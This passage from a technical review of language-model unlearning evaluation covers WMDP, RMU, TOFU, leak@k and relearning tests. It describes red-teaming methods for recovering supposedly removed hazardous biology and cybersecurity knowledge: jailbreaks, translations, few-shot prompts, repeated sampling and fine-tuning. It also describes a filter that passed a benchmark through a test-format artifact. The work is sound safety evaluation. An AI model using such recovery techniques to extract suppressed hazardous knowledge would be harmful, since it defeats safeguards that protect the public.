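| … with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 | 68.2 |
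| … with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 | 67.1 |

RMU did best. On Zephyr-7B, it removed about five-sixths of the above-chance score in both subjects while lowering the MMLU score by only one point. SCRUB removed about half of the above-chance score in biology, but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SCRUB, because earlier work had found that it performs poorly without most of the relevant training data.

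The biology score after RMU was still above chance. With 1,273 questions, random guessing would rarely score above 28%. But a model could beat chance without any leftover hazardous knowledge, for example by ruling out implausible options. Comparison with a model retrained without the hazardous data would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues did not have one.

The MMLU average hides a much larger loss in virology, where Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a loss of that size in one subject would lower the average by less than half a point. Zephyr's computer security score also dropped sharply, though the model kept most of its performance in college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU unlearns too much. They attributed this partly to Wikitext, which gives the method little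 information about how to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. They encouraged others to find a use for the retain texts they had set aside.

Li and colleagues also made a first attempt to recover the knowledge. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a string of characters that would force the model to answer. It got an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500, though it covered just two questions, one from each subject. Further training brought the cybersecurity knowledge back, and they presented unlearning as a protection for models that people can use only through a company's servers.

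### The same method on physics, law and economics

Li and colleagues supplied three harmless testbeds alongside the hazardous one. In each, a model must forget one subject covered by MMLU while keeping the rest, and the texts used for unlearning come from openly licensed textbooks. The team tried RMU on Zephyr-7B and tested the model on a neighbouring subject each time: mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law and econometrics for economics.

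| Subject to forget | Target, before → after | Whole of MMLU, before → after | Neighbouring subject, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | 58.6 → 57.1 | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | 58.6 → 54.5 | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | 58.6 → 55.0 | 45.6 → 41.2 |

RMU removed a similar share of the model's above-chance score on all these subjects, with losses of 84% for hazardous biology, 86% for physics, 91% for law and 93% for economics. The damage to neighbouring knowledge varied much more. The model lost 21% of its above-chance score in econometrics, 56% in mathematics, 74% in jurisprudence and 97% in virology.

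For this method and model, the harmless subjects would have predicted the fall in hazardous scores well, but not the loss of knowledge in neighbouring subjects. Some of the variation in that loss comes from the choice of neighbour. Virology overlaps heavily with the biology RMU was supposed to remove, while a student can learn a lot of economics without any econometrics. The physics result is also hard to interpret, because Zephyr was weak in physics and mathematics to begin with.

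*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses the three subjects for experiments in its main text and reports its results on hazardous knowledge in an appendix.

### The withheld questions

The screening had removed the most sensitive questions, so a method might lower the public score without removing the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld from publication. Before unlearning, models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. After RMU, their accuracy fell to a similar level on both.

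This is good but narrow evidence that the screening didn't make the public questions a poor guide to the withheld ones, and that RMU's effect extended to material too hazardous to publish. It also makes it less likely that Li and colleagues merely tuned their method to the public questions.

However, the withheld questions came from the same pool and reflect the same experts' ideas of what an attacker would need to know. If the forget texts also included the papers behind the withheld questions, the check is weak evidence of how the method handles knowledge from other sources. With only 122 questions, the margin of error is roughly eight or nine percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. It covered only biology, and outsiders can't repeat it without the questions.

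The more serious limitation is that both sets are multiple-choice. WMDP uses public questions as a proxy for more sensitive ones, and a model's choice among four options as a proxy for its ability to help someone carry out an attack. The check addresses only the first proxy. A model that can no longer choose the right letter might still explain a procedure when asked in another way. Or it might never have been able to give useful help, even when it scored well.

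Li and colleagues noted that a model could answer many of WMDP's biology questions from memorised facts, since the questions drew on open-access papers that were probably in its training data. The questions also don't test whether a model would give an attacker the information in a useful form during planning, and the list of questions stays fixed as threats change. The researchers warned that using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and suggested tests based on open-ended conversations.

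Many researchers have used the benchmark less cautiously. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP, and many more that added one or two other datasets with similar weaknesses.

### Forget texts written by a language model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, say that having experts curate forget texts for hazardous knowledge can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a new danger would need a new set. They asked whether a language model could write the texts given only the name of a subject.

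The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a word such as "biosecurity" and had it divide the subject into ten parts. For each part, the model listed 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, 800 in all. It then wrote five short textbook chapters on each point. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and used the 20,000 longest as the forget texts.

Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with the official WMDP texts and two cheaper alternatives. One was a list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini produced from a simple prompt, and the other consisted of relevant passages that it had picked out of large public text collections. They also tried to remove Harry Potter, where they compared the textbooks with excerpts from the novels. In each case, they used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and three methods: RMU, ELM and Representation Rerouting, which also changes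 activations. They combined forgetting and retention in one score:

U = −0.5 × S_f + 0.5 × S_r

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the forget questions, and S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests. For example, applying RMU to Mistral with the official biology texts lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54%, and lowered the general scores by 5.2% on average. That gives a U of about 24.5.

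The score has a different ceiling for each subject. If Mistral fell exactly to chance with no other damage, it would score about 31 for biology but only 20 for cybersecurity, because it did worse on cybersecurity before unlearning. The averages below cover all six combinations of model and method, and are therefore only comparable within a row. Some individual test scores in the paper don't match its averages for general ability, so small differences in U don't mean much.

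| Subject | Expert texts or book excerpts | Synthetic textbooks | Selected passages | Simple list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 22.4 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | not tested | not tested |

For biology, the official texts worked better than the textbooks in five of the six combinations. This may partly be because the official texts were closer to the questions, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the textbooks starting from a single word. With RMU, both the textbooks and the official texts lowered Mistral's biology accuracy to 30.9%. On Llama-3, the textbooks lowered it only to 49.2%, while the official texts lowered it to 27.8%. So RMU can generalise from texts with no special connection to the questions, but it didn't do so reliably.

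The textbooks lead the official texts on average in cybersecurity mainly because Representation Rerouting badly damaged Mistral when it used the official texts. The official texts did slightly better in four of the six combinations. A different set of cybersecurity texts that another team had scraped and filtered more simply averaged only 4.3. The choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of method, so a poor result with one set doesn't prove that the method is weak.

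The result was clearest for Harry Potter, where the textbooks outperformed the excerpts in all six combinations, even though the excerpts are the texts a publisher would want a model to forget. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the synthetic texts. When they had GPT-4o-mini write chapters without the intermediate steps, the texts became more repetitive and the average for Harry Potter fell from 28.1 to 21.7. The average for biology fell from 17.8 to 14.2, while cybersecurity barely changed.

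The type of test may also explain part of the textbooks' advantage on Harry Potter. The test used multiple-choice questions about facts, and a textbook chapter about the novels states facts. A novel consists largely of dialogue and description, much of it not specific to Harry Potter. The excerpts might have done better on a test of whether the model could still continue a passage from the books. The textbooks worked much better than the excerpts on Harry Potter but worse than the official texts on biology, so the harmless experiment would have been a bad guide to the best forget texts for the hazardous one.

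A model can also write the texts for its own unlearning. Mistral's textbooks worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, though Llama-3 did worse with its own biology texts. Jin and colleagues had earlier found something similar for the famous people in RWKU.

*From Domains to Instances* (2026), which proposes a rival way of generating forget texts, reported less favourable results for the textbooks in a later comparison on Llama-3-8B. In one run, the textbooks lowered biology accuracy to 33% but also cut the MMLU score by 29%. In two other runs, MMLU fell by no more than 10%, but biology accuracy stayed at about 60%.

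## Do the scores survive small changes to the test?

Most unlearning scores come from a fixed list of questions in a single format. They are useful only if the model would behave much the same when asked in a slightly different way. The tests of the WHP model had already cast doubt on this, because the model appeared to know far more about Harry Potter when answering trivia questions than when completing sentences.

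In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues looked for the same problem in several testbeds. Nearly half of the 72 papers they surveyed used one of five sets of forget questions, including those of TOFU, WMDP and "Who's Harry Potter?", and these papers had received over 80% of the citations. A flaw in a few testbeds can therefore affect a large part of the field.

The researchers deliberately made their tests easy to pass. Each question had to be in English, make sense to a person and stay on the testbed's subject. They didn't use automated searches for strange strings or look inside the model. They call this the weakest reasonable threat model (a description of what an attacker can do).

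### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Each TOFU question concerns one invented author, whom the model should either forget or remember. Thaker and colleagues combined one question of each kind in a single prompt. In one example, the first question asks for an author born in Astana, whom the model should have forgotten, and the second asks for an author born in Accra, whom it should still know. As hoped, the retrained reference model failed to name the first author and correctly named the second, Adwoa Ampomah.

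The unlearned models tended to treat both questions the same way. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and then corrupts the numerical form of the prompt. In this example, the classifier didn't flag the prompt, and the model named both authors. More often, models using either method refused to answer both questions, so their scores for the retained authors fell sharply. Gradient ascent scored lower than these two methods when the questions were asked separately, but its score barely changed when they were asked together.

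Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, extended the experiment to four testbeds in a benchmark called BLUR (RUBY in one version of the paper). For each retained question, they measured how much of the wording of the original model's answer appeared in the unlearned model's answer. The table shows this overlap, from 0 to 1, first when the question was asked alone and then when it followed a forget question.

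| Testbed | Gradient ascent | NPO | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| Harry Potter | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| WMDP | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| RWKU | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

The proportional loss was smallest on TOFU for all three methods. A researcher who tried mixed questions only on TOFU's invented authors would have underestimated the problem on WMDP and on the real people in RWKU.

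These numbers probably overstate the damage, because Hu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the original model. In one of their examples, a question about Euler's theorem in number theory follows one about norovirus. The original Zephyr-7B worded its explanation quite differently there than when asked about the theorem alone, so some of the lost overlap would have occurred without unlearning. The unlearned model's answers show clearer damage. It gave a garbled but recognisable explanation when asked about the theorem alone, but after the norovirus question its answer turned into a row of hash signs before it reached Euler.

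Anyone can split these prompts back into two questions, which isn't possible with some real questions. Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. One model that had unlearned Harry Potter just repeated this question. A judge model gave most answers full marks for revealing nothing about Harry Potter. But over 80% of the answers scored below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*.

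It's unclear what an ideal answer would be. Someone who had read only Tolkien could explain the Ring and admit to not knowing the wand, but a retrained model might invent something about the wand. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by writing two sets of documents, one to forget and one to retain, that share some facts. A model retrained on only the retain set would still know the shared facts, so an unlearning method should keep them and remove only the facts unique to the forget set.

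### A hazardous term in a wrong answer

Thaker and colleagues made an even smaller change to the questions that check retention after WMDP unlearning. In each MMLU question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the biology texts to be unlearned. They left out questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option could be correct. The replacement should make most questions easier because a virus is an implausible answer to them, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher.

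After RMU, accuracy fell by 28% on the modified MMLU questions and by nearly 30% on college biology. These are presumably percentage points, since the scores ended up near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than chance in every subject tested. RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous texts, and a single term from those texts seems to have been enough to disrupt its activations on the whole question.

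Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with terms picked at random from a longer list. For example, they added the option "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme, to one algebra question. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a smaller but still substantial loss. The accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than one point. This weakness therefore seems to come from how RMU works, not from unlearning methods in general.

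The ordinary MMLU score hadn't shown this damage at all. RMU had looked like the least damaging method on WMDP partly because few MMLU questions mention anything in the texts it was used to unlearn. A biology student's questions would mention that material much more often.

### Passing the test with a filter

A method can do well just by detecting which questions are forget questions, if they are easy to tell from retain questions. Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this on TOFU with a program that searches each question and answer for the full name of an author to forget and, when it finds one, replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." The program blocked every forget question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% of them in the 10% task, where it missed one that gave only a surname. It didn't block any retain questions.

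The filter works because nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name. It removes nothing from the model, and someone might get around it by describing an author without naming them. It also wouldn't pass TOFU's comparison with the retrained reference, because a filter that blocks every answer leaves no probabilities to compare. The result therefore counts more against papers that report only accuracy on TOFU than against the full testbed.

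In a more worrying case, the researchers apparently didn't know what their filter had learned. The first version of the ECO paper claimed state-of-the-art results on WMDP. Its filter was a classifier that had learned from the test questions instead of the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. The test software adds a sentence naming the subject to each question. The MMLU subjects used often included the word "college", while the WMDP subjects didn't, and the classifier used this difference to separate the two groups perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the added sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two groups.

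They also built their own classifier. When they trained it on the WMDP texts, it did no better than chance on the questions, because scientific articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. This lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, and left virology at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% after RMU. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy only to 39.8%, compared with 28.2% after RMU.

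A filter can be a reasonable safeguard for a model that people use through a company's servers, but the benchmark gives little idea of how well the filter would handle questions unlike those in the test. Thaker and colleagues recommend that testbeds use several question formats and hold some back, including formats that a method's developers haven't seen. Held-out questions wouldn't solve every problem, though. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) explains that the forget texts often cover only part of the knowledge people want removed, and that the rest of the training data may contain similar information.

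### Rephrased questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, changed the form of the questions but kept their content. They translated questions, turned them into poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words and added filler text. They also tried five-shot prompting, which puts five answered questions before the real one. The five came from other subjects, such as law or physics, so they didn't give away the answer.

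The researchers tested RMU and LLMU on two models. They used LLMU as a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. They tried to remove both WMDP's hazardous knowledge and ordinary biology, using Wikipedia articles for the latter. The table shows some of their results in percent. The last column counts only questions for which the model chose one of the four options.

| Subject, model and method | Direct score | Score with the most effective change | Accuracy when the model answered, before → after the change |
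|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity, Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| Hazardous biology, Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 27.4 (five law questions) | 39.1 → 35.0 |
| Ordinary biology, Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 11.7 | 39.6 (five chemistry questions) | 57.2 → 64.3 |
| Ordinary biology, Llama-3-8B, RMU | 13.6 | 37.6 (five jurisprudence questions) | 34.2 → 42.4 |

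The largest increase Doshi and Stickland report is 1,750%, for hazardous cybersecurity in Farsi, where the score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both scores are below the 25% that guessing would earn, which is possible because Doshi and Stickland count a missing answer as wrong. Li and colleagues' program always picks the most probable of the four letters, which is why the same released RMU model scores 31.2% on hazardous biology in their test and 14.6% in Doshi and Stickland's.

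Dividing the score by the model's accuracy on the questions it answered gives the share of questions it answered. For cybersecurity, this share was about 2% in the direct test and 38% in Farsi. The translation made the model answer much more often, but not more accurately. The direct score was 1% mainly because the model rarely answered. When it did, it was right about half the time, although that figure is based on only around 40 answers.

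How the researchers chose their models probably made this effect larger. They adjusted most of the methods until the direct score fell below 20%, which favours models that don't answer. Reporting only the most effective of many prompts also exaggerates the recovery a little, since one may do well by luck.

The increase for LLMU on hazardous biology is stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because 37.4% is clearly above chance. For RMU on Llama-3-8B, no change to the prompt raised accuracy above 35% on the WMDP's hazardous biology questions that the model answered. Doshi and Stickland treated accuracy below 35% as too close to guessing. On ordinary biology, the model's accuracy reached 42.4%.

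Later work has made such changes part of the test. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses reworded questions, some preceded by examples from the retain set, and has a language model judge the answers. For retained questions, it doesn't take the worst result over all the rewordings, because a new wording can produce a different but equally valid answer.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that many unlearning methods failed once the prompt contained previous dialogue or a correction. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the model's writing worse. The study used only multiple-choice questions and two models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

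### Scores under pressure

In August 2026, Diamant and colleagues published WMDP++, which extends WMDP in two ways. It reports a model's highest accuracy on the hazardous questions under several kinds of jailbreak, and it adds harmless questions close to the hazardous subjects. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Method | Direct questions | Under pressure | MMLU | Neighbouring knowledge |
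|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad (limits conflict with retain texts) | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |

RMU and SimNPO score almost the same under direct questioning, but under pressure SimNPO recovers most of the original score, while RMU stays close to chance. Diamant and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU erases knowledge much more robustly.

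However, RMU also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge to 26%, about chance level, and the MMLU score from 60% to 40%. A model that can barely answer any biology question will also fail the hazardous ones, whatever jailbreak someone uses. RMU's apparent robustness on this model may therefore come from general damage to its abilities.

General damage can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO scored even lower on MMLU and still leaked under pressure. RMU also did better on Zephyr-7B, for which Diamant and colleagues used the model that Li and colleagues released. Its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 31.7% to 36.4% under pressure, the lowest pressure score of the five methods. MMLU fell by just one point. Even there, its score on neighbouring knowledge dropped from 98% to 47%. The Zephyr results are better evidence that RMU resists these particular jailbreaks, though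 they also suggest that it loses a lot of harmless biology in the process.

The neighbouring-knowledge scores are based on only 100 questions per subject, so a score of 26% has a margin of error of about nine points. GPT-5.2, a language model, wrote the questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, even though they were supposed to require expert knowledge and it got only 69% on WMDP. The questions may be easier than intended, or their wording may give away the answers.

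A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr answered only 28% of the neighbouring biology questions correctly, but it got 93% when the prompt began with other questions from the same set and their answers. Putting ordinary biology questions before the hazardous ones raised its score on the hazardous questions from 26.6% to 55.8%. Testing without examples had therefore exaggerated both the intended forgetting and the accidental damage. Models unlearned with the other methods mostly stayed near chance or got worse when given such examples.

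The pressure score isn't always the worst case either. On Zephyr, SimNPO scored 45.6% on direct questions and 41.4% under pressure, because the jailbreaks disrupted the model's answers more than they improved them. A worst-case score would also include the direct result.

### Asking the same question many times

A forgotten answer can appear when the same prompt is repeated, as Shostack found when he asked the WHP model twice what a muggle is. Most unlearning tests can't catch this because they use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the forgotten answer is less probable than another, a greedy test may never show it.

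Suppose that one answer in a hundred leaks the secret, and that each answer is an independent sample. The probability of at least one leak in k answers is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

If a secret appears in 1% of a model's answers, someone who asks 200 times has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A test that samples only one answer would miss it 99% of the time.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a general measure. They score how much each answer reveals on a scale from 0 to 1, and define

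leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent answers to the same question. If each score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks.

One could estimate this by generating k answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The researchers therefore generate a larger number of answers, n, and average over all the ways to choose k of them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

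1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 2 of 10 answers leak, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them avoid both leaks. The estimate of leak@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. In their experiments, the team generated 200 answers to each question and calculated leak@k for k up to 128.

Two models with the same single-sample score (leak@1) on a testbed can have very different leak@200 scores, depending on how their leaks are spread over the questions. If every question leaks in 1% of answers, leak@1 is 1% and leak@200 is 87%. If one question in a hundred leaks every time and the others never do, leak@1 is also 1%, but leak@200 stays at 1%.

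Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens, while top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, a high temperature had little effect when p was 0.2, probably because the limit often left only one token to choose from. A high p increased leakage even at a low temperature. Once the model has picked the first token of a forbidden answer, it often gives the remaining tokens high probability.

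The table shows results for the 10% TOFU task on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer.

| Model or method | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
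| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's leak@128 of 0.745 does not clearly show that unlearning failed, because the retrained reference model, which was never trained on these authors, also "leaked" on 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Many TOFU answers, such as a genre or a parent's occupation, are easy to guess with enough attempts. In one of the team's examples from MUSE, a retrained model even produced the correct number of a new Polish bus route, 669, in one of 64 samples.

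With one sample, NPO moved the score about 69% of the way from the original model to the reference, but only 53% with 128 samples. Sampling exposed extra retained knowledge, but much less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

The judge's mistakes add up the same way real leaks do. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers at random, it would flag at least one of 128 harmless answers 72% of the time. Comparing a model with the reference helps here too, as long as the judge makes mistakes equally often on both.

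Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method, RULE, that repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again. It kept leak@128 to 0.041 while preserving the model's score on retained questions. That score is impressive if the goal is to stop the answers from appearing, but it is far below the reference, so RULE must have suppressed even lucky guesses. RULE also samples from the forget questions during training, so its score on them is weak evidence about reworded questions. On MUSE's news articles, where RULE had to construct its own questions, leak@128 was still 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO.

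Repeated sampling is harder to interpret on WMDP because the questions are multiple choice. A model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in ten attempts. The team therefore also removed the options and had a language model judge the written answers. The model unlearned with RMU showed almost no leakage when sampling was nearly deterministic, but more as the randomness and the number of samples increased. The model unlearned with NPO showed none because it produced gibberish.

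WMDP has no retrained reference in this comparison, so it's unclear how many of RMU's leaks were lucky guesses. For hazardous knowledge, it also matters whether the person asking can pick out one correct procedure among 127 wrong ones. By contrast, a single leaked sample can be enough to expose a private address or a passage from a novel.

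## How can a test tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge?

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers, so they can reveal leftover knowledge but can't rule it out. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) criticise the field for relying largely on behavioural tests, which don't check what remains inside the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise account of what removal would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and every text says so, then train a model in each world and make it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

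I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for answers that can't be inferred from general knowledge, such as an exact year. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so researchers look for signs that the weights still reveal the answer.

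### The problem with further training

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether the knowledge comes back. If the knowledge is still in the weights, brief training may undo the suppression. A model that has lost the knowledge should need as much training to relearn it as a model that never had it.

Further training can teach a model the answer anew as well as recover suppressed knowledge. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the WHP model on sentences from the first three Harry Potter books, but Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that such text directly answers some test prompts, such as one asking who Harry's friends are. Counting training steps doesn't settle the matter either, because whether 100 steps is fast depends on how many a model with no prior knowledge would need. Some unlearning methods also aim to make further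 training less effective, so a model may relearn slowly even though it still has the knowledge.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training on text that doesn't contain the answers, or by giving the same training to a model that never learned the target.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger take the first approach. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, none of which helps in guessing the others. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining should undo any general suppression of such answers, but it can't teach the model the facts in the test.

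They built four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century;
- questions from MMLU, grouped into broad subjects that share little information;
- questions from WMDP, after removing those that overlapped or tested skills;
- invented people with random years of birth.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, which had learned the first three kinds in pretraining. The researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. Each set had five groups of 157 facts, four for retraining and one for the test. The researchers ran each experiment twice, with a different test group each time.

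The three unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. To check that the forgetting wasn't tied to one format, Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material to keep. The result is a ratio:

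recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

For example, suppose a model has unlearned that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. One can retrain it on the first fact, which gives no clue to the second, and then ask it to pick Pac-Man's release year from four options. To use invented numbers, if the original model gets 80 of 100 such questions right, the unlearned model gets 30, and retraining on other facts raises that to 72, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%.

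The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still get about 25 questions right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. If we count only points above chance, the model in the example recovered 47 of 55, or 85%.

For the facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%. Accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining, so the need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain the high recovery rates.

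The design depends on the facts being independent, meaning that learning some of them doesn't help a model guess the rest. To check this for the birthdays, the team took a Llama-3 that had never seen any of the invented people, retrained it on some of their birthdays and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above chance. But the margin of error was over five points, and the team always reported the best result over several learning rates and stages of training, which tends to raise the score. So the retraining questions probably didn't help the model answer the others. The team couldn't run this check on the real facts, because no copy of Llama-3 lacks them. The assumption that those facts are independent rests on judgement, though it is hard to see how one historical date could reveal another.

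A test for hidden knowledge should find it when it is known to be there. To check whether retraining does this, Deeb and Roger taught a model some birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then made the model unlearn those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, compared with 82% on other birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

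Although a high recovery rate shows that knowledge remained, a low rate doesn't show that it was removed. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

### The result that changed

The birthdays gave a different result from the other facts. After gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Since the original model can't have scored above 100%, the unlearned models must have scored below 35%, close to the 31.2% scored by the model that had never learned the birthdays. Most of the knowledge came back only after RMU.

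Deeb and Roger first reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the information, but their original list accidentally gave some names two different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they removed them and the result changed. A later correction to Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post about the paper, says that tests like TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then remove them, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This is the kind of evidence that had been missing for text-only models, though it comes from one dataset.

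It's not clear why the birthdays were easier to remove. They are random, unlike the other facts, and the model learned them at a different time. A reader of the post suggested that a model has to memorise random facts one by one. This could make them easier to erase and keep retraining on some from reviving others. Roger found this plausible but replied that exact historical years also seem isolated, and those came back. Spreading the same invented birthdays through a pretraining corpus would help separate the two explanations.

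Another reader asked whether the test is too strict. Unlearning might remove everything about Harry Potter but leave a gap so well defined that a little related text would let the model recover the rest. Roger answered that an attacker, or the model itself, might also be able to use the gap. Deeb and Roger's definition supports him, because if the gap reveals which answers were correct, the weights still contain information about them. The objection is stronger for connected material such as a plot, where one fact can help a model infer another even if the weights retain no trace of the second.

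### General text that brought back exact passages

Hu, Fu and colleagues also kept the answers out of the training text, but they used material that anyone could find or write. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite it, then applied unlearning to the same excerpt. Next they trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. They then gave the model the first half of 15 passages of 80 words and scored how closely its continuations matched the real ones, using a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84.

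| Method | After unlearning | After training on general facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| … with retain loss | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| … with closeness penalty | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Part of the increase may come from the model writing ordinary English again. Any fluent continuation shares some common words with the original, and a score near zero suggests the output was gibberish. In MUSE, a model not trained on the novels scored 0.14 on a similar measure. But a model can't reach 0.78 through fluency alone, and it couldn't have learned the original wording from a few facts about the characters.

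In a clearer control on TOFU, the team made Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors, retrained it on text that mentioned only one book by each, and asked it for the others. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of retraining on text about the first book, it gave the correct title, but by 48 steps it had begun to imitate that text and answered "Promise by the River Algiers". A relearning test can therefore miss knowledge if the retraining is too long or too short.

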